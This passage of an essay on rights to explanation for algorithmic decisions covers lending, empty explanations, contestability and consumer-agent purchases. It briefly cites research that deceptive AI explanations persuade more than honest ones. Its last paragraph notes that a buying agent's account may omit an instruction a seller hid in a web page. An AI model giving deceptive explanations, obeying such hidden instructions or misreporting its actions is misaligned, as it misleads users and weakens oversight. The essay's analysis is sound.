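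Explanations can even improve outcomes. Suppose an opaque model judges 9,000 of 10,000 applicants correctly and a readable one judges 8,900 correctly. If applicants who understand their refusals get 150 mistakes corrected that nobody would otherwise have noticed, the readable model ends up with 50 more correct decisions than the opaque one. If they get only 50 corrected, it ends up with 50 fewer. Wrongly accepted borrowers won't complain, so explanations don't help correct those mistakes. A lender therefore has to measure whether giving reasons reduces overall accuracy.

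Cordasco and colleagues object that in some decisions nobody can set the criteria in advance, and the decision-maker has to discover them along the way. A publisher choosing first novels might be an example. If she had to give reasons that outsiders could verify, she would probably choose worse books because they were easier to defend. Cordasco and colleagues conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to detailed explanations, though legality, fairness or trust may support one in particular cases. The objection is weak for lending, where everyone agrees that the question is who will repay. It is stronger for hiring, at least for jobs in which nobody can say beforehand what a good candidate looks like.

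### The double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, support a right to explanation but object to demands for a system's inner workings. They think people should expect much the same explanation from machines as from humans. A loan officer who turns someone down after an interview gives a reason or two, and hardly anyone asks for more. They quote a researcher who says that human lending decisions depend largely on the first few seconds and on how much the officer likes the applicant, so that a well-dressed young person does better than an unshaven one. The officer may not be aware of this, and nobody demands that he describe how his brain works.

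Even after months of thought, people usually explain a big decision in a few sentences, saying which factor mattered most and why. Zerilli and colleagues want machines to give reasons of that kind. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", explaining a system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and goals. They say that more technical detail often makes an explanation less clear.

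Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, respond with the example of the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor reported the wrong angle, and the plane's software pushed the nose down. In terms of beliefs and goals, the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This explanation leaves out the most important fact, that the designers had let the software rely so heavily on one sensor.

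Günther and Kasirzadeh give two general reasons for asking for more transparency from machines than from people. First, engineers can examine and change a program far more easily than a brain. When they can provide extra transparency without unreasonable drawbacks, there is a default reason to do so. Second, because people control a program's design, they are more responsible for what it does than for what another person decides. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that other considerations can override the default, for instance if it would keep a valuable but opaque system out of use.

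Much of this dispute disappears once it is clear who wants the explanation. An accident investigator needs the system's design, and being told "it believed the nose was too high" would not help her. A loan applicant needs the kind of reason a good loan officer would give.

A loan applicant should probably get more reliable reasons from software than from a person, though they needn't be longer. People often misreport their own reasons, and a lender can't rerun a loan officer's decision with one fact changed, as it easily can with a model. The need for reliable reasons is also more urgent with software, because a fault in the model affects every applicant, while an officer's prejudice affects only the people he sees.

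If the rules on explanation were stricter for algorithmic decisions than for human ones, a lender could escape them by going back to human loan officers, who may rely on first impressions. American credit law avoids this by requiring lenders to give reasons for a refusal, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

People say they want explanations for practical purposes. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) quotes an American participant as saying, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another participant pointed out that a person who gets an explanation might realise there is no reason to appeal. But an explanation could also make people accept a decision without helping them understand it.

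Psychologists have found signs of this in everyday dealings between people. In 1978 Ellen Langer and co-authors described an experiment in which somebody asked to go first at a photocopier. When the person asked to copy five pages and gave no reason, 60 percent of people agreed. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, 93 percent agreed, about as many as for a real reason. For 20 pages the empty reason worked no better than none, so people seem to have listened more carefully when the favor was larger.

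Later researchers gave software users such empty, or "placebic", explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises several of these studies. In a 2019 study, explanations increased people's trust in an app that recommended healthy choices, and empty explanations increased it as much as real ones. In a 2021 study, people overestimated how well they had understood an explanation, and lowered their estimate after taking a test. A third study, however, found that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

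Shymanski and colleagues ran an experiment with 189 Americans, who had to choose the best age for various invented people to start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Participants practised on ten cases and then took a test of ten more. During practice, one group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The third got useful ones, for instance that a person who will live a long time should file late to get larger monthly payments.

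| Group (63 people each) | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 2.87 years |
| Empty explanations | 3.05 years |
| Useful explanations | 2.52 years |

People given useful explanations outperformed those given empty ones by about six months, a difference too large to put down to chance. Their four-month advantage over people given no explanations was less certain, but they earned clearly larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups. People were equally satisfied with the software whether its explanations were useful or empty. Those who did better in the test were more satisfied with their practice, but the kind of explanation made no clear difference to that satisfaction. A lender that tested its refusal letters by asking customers whether they were satisfied might therefore never notice that the letters contained no useful explanation.

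The participants were learning a task, and nobody had refused them anything, so they may have read less carefully than an angry applicant would. The photocopier result suggests that people are less likely to accept an empty explanation when more is at stake. But paying attention doesn't protect them against a plausible lie. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports the finding in its title, and also that deceptive explanations can strengthen belief in misinformation.

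In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people recruited online made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation of its fairness. The explanations made their decisions fairer, but the sample is small, and a real parole board might react differently.

None of these experiments measured how many mistaken decisions people got reversed. A better experiment would send refusals to several hundred people, half of them by mistake, and give each person no reasons, uninformative reasons or useful ones. Good explanations should lead people to contest more of the mistaken refusals and fewer of the correct ones. Explanations that only reduced the total number of complaints would benefit the company rather than the people it refused.

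### What it takes to overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make a lender change its mind by its own standards. They distinguish three decisions, which for a loan can be written as

ideal decision: accept if y = 1

warranted decision: accept if p(x) > τ

actual decision: accept if p̂(x̃) > τ

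Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay, which nobody knows yet. The true probability that somebody with his details repays is p(x), and τ is the lender's cut-off. The lender has only x̃, the details in its file, and p̂, its model's estimate of that probability. A refusal is open to challenge if the lender would have approved the loan had it known either y or p(x).

Suppose the cut-off is 90 percent and the model gives the applicant 88. Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that should count:

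- A fact in the file is wrong, and with the right one he would get 93 percent.
- The lender could have trained other models that were just as good, and some of them would have accepted him, so the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice.
- The model ignored something that changes the picture, such as a signed contract for a better job.

Ordinary explanations are weaker evidence that a model is wrong about a particular person. An attribution might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This odd result suggests that the model is wrong about some people like him, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong about him.

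The second kind of evidence is the hardest to use. The applicant can't train rival models, and if the lender accepted everyone any good model would accept, it would in effect lower its cut-off. Having a person take a second look at borderline cases seems more reasonable.

Huang and Grote point out that a counterfactual explanation that helps a person plan has to name something he can change, while one that exposes discrimination usually names something he can't, such as his race. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely do both. Testing forbidden features one at a time can also miss discrimination, because a model might reject a black woman whom it would have accepted only if both her race and her sex were different. With *k* forbidden features there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to test, which is seven for three features and 1,023 for ten.

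One proposal is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with a caseworker to help choose them. The number is limited because unlimited questions could reveal other people's data or let somebody copy the model. The proposal also includes a much simpler way to find errors in a person's file, which is to show them the file and ask whether it is right.

### A basic explanation

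In January 2026, BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, published *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, a paper on Article 86. The paper says an explanation should cover the purpose of the system, the specific data it used, and how it got from the data to the result. BEUC wants companies to send explanations without waiting for a request. If a company thinks it doesn't owe an explanation, BEUC wants it to promptly say why. People who suspect a breach of the Act could then take the explanation to the authorities.

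Sending explanations unprompted is the most valuable of these proposals, because so few people ask for them. BEUC also hopes that explanations will reveal whether a system used biased data or lacked proper validation. That is too much to expect of a letter to one consumer, and a regulator is much better placed to find out.

For any decision with serious consequences, a basic explanation should say:

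1. what the system did, whether a person considered the case, and who is responsible for the decision
2. which facts about the person it used
3. which reasons decided the case, and whether dealing with one of them would be enough
4. briefly, why the decision-maker thinks those reasons are relevant
5. how to correct a fact, add a missing one or ask for a review.

The third item follows the advice in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* that explanations should name every reason, or say that there is more than one. That study used language models as readers, so it isn't evidence of how real applicants behave, but the advice is sensible anyway. If there are too many reasons to list, the company has to guess which ones the person could use. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) calls this a paradox, because respecting people's autonomy then means making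 assumptions about what they value. The company can reduce the guesswork by letting people ask a second question.

People who get what they wanted may need an explanation too. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which consulted experts on the GDPR, holds that the standard should be the same whether a decision is good or bad for the person. A borrower who gets a loan at a high interest rate, for example, has an obvious reason to check his file. For favourable decisions, providing the explanation on request would usually be enough.

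Vredenburgh would decide when people are owed more explanation by looking first at the stakes, and then at whether the decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement rather than distributing a benefit. The number of other chances people have also matters. If every lender used the same score, one mistake would shut an applicant out everywhere, so he would need a more detailed explanation than if ten lenders used ten different scores. Evidence of a mistake is another reason to explain more.

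### A loan, a film, a triage score and a purchase

A basic explanation for the refused applicant, whom the lender scored at 285, could be quite short:

> Our scoring system refused your application, and no member of staff read it. You needed 300 points and scored 285. Everyone starts with 300. You gained 60 for your income of £30,000 and 5 for your year at your current address, and lost 80 for two missed payments, in March and July last year. We count missed payments because people who have missed some are more likely to miss others. If any of this is wrong, or there is something else we should know, you can reply to this letter and a member of staff will reconsider your application.

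The applicant can see the other man's missed payment in this, if there is one, and work out for himself that £7,500 more income would be enough. A lender with a more complicated model couldn't print the whole calculation, but it could still list the facts it used and the decisive reasons. If the applicant disputes the decision, he should be able to put a few questions to the model with an adviser's help.

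A film recommendation needs almost no explanation. The viewer can ignore it and choose another film, so nobody owes her an explanation she hasn't asked for. "Because you watched two westerns" is a courtesy, and a button that removes the westerns from her history would be more useful. If she suspects that the service hides films by women, she can't find out from an explanation of her own recommendation. Somebody would have to compare thousands of recommendations.

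The medical case is harder because an app's provider and its patients want different things. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) observes that explanations in symptom-checking apps are meant to make people trust the advice enough to follow it, which reduces the burden on the health system. Patients want to know what is wrong with them. A provider could therefore count an explanation as a success because patients followed the advice, even if they didn't understand the explanation.

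Suppose a man hits his head, and a hospital's software gives him a low urgency score. Tested accuracy matters more here than in lending, and an explanation mustn't delay treatment. A brief one can still be very useful: "You're in the less urgent group because you didn't pass out and you aren't being sick. Tell the nurse now if you take blood thinners." Blood thinners make bleeding in the skull more likely, and the software may not have had that information. The nurse needs to see which facts it had and which were missing. If the man comes to harm, he and his family are owed a full account afterwards, with the records behind it.

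The purchase differs from the other three because the agent is supposed to work for the person who wants the explanation. A woman asks her agent for a printer under £200, and it spends £189 at a shop she has never heard of, which doesn't accept returns. She is entitled to an explanation for the same reason that a client is entitled to one from a buyer who spends her money, even though she isn't at the mercy of an institution in Vredenburgh's sense. The explanation should cover what the agent bought, how it understood her instructions, which alternatives it rejected and why, whether anybody paid to influence the choice, and how to cancel.

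She will probably ask why it didn't use a shop she knows. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs and goals, compared answers to that kind of question with fuller explanations, asking people which they preferred and how much they trusted the system. Given what Shymanski and colleagues found, it would also be worth testing which kind of explanation helps people notice a bad purchase.

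When an agent is buying a printer that the user can't return, the timing of its explanation matters more than the wording. The agent should give its reasons and ask for the user's approval before it pays. For a £4 pack of paper, a line of explanation on the receipt is enough. If the agent has already paid and the bank won't refund the money, the user also needs the log, because the agent's own account may leave out an instruction that the seller hid in its web page.
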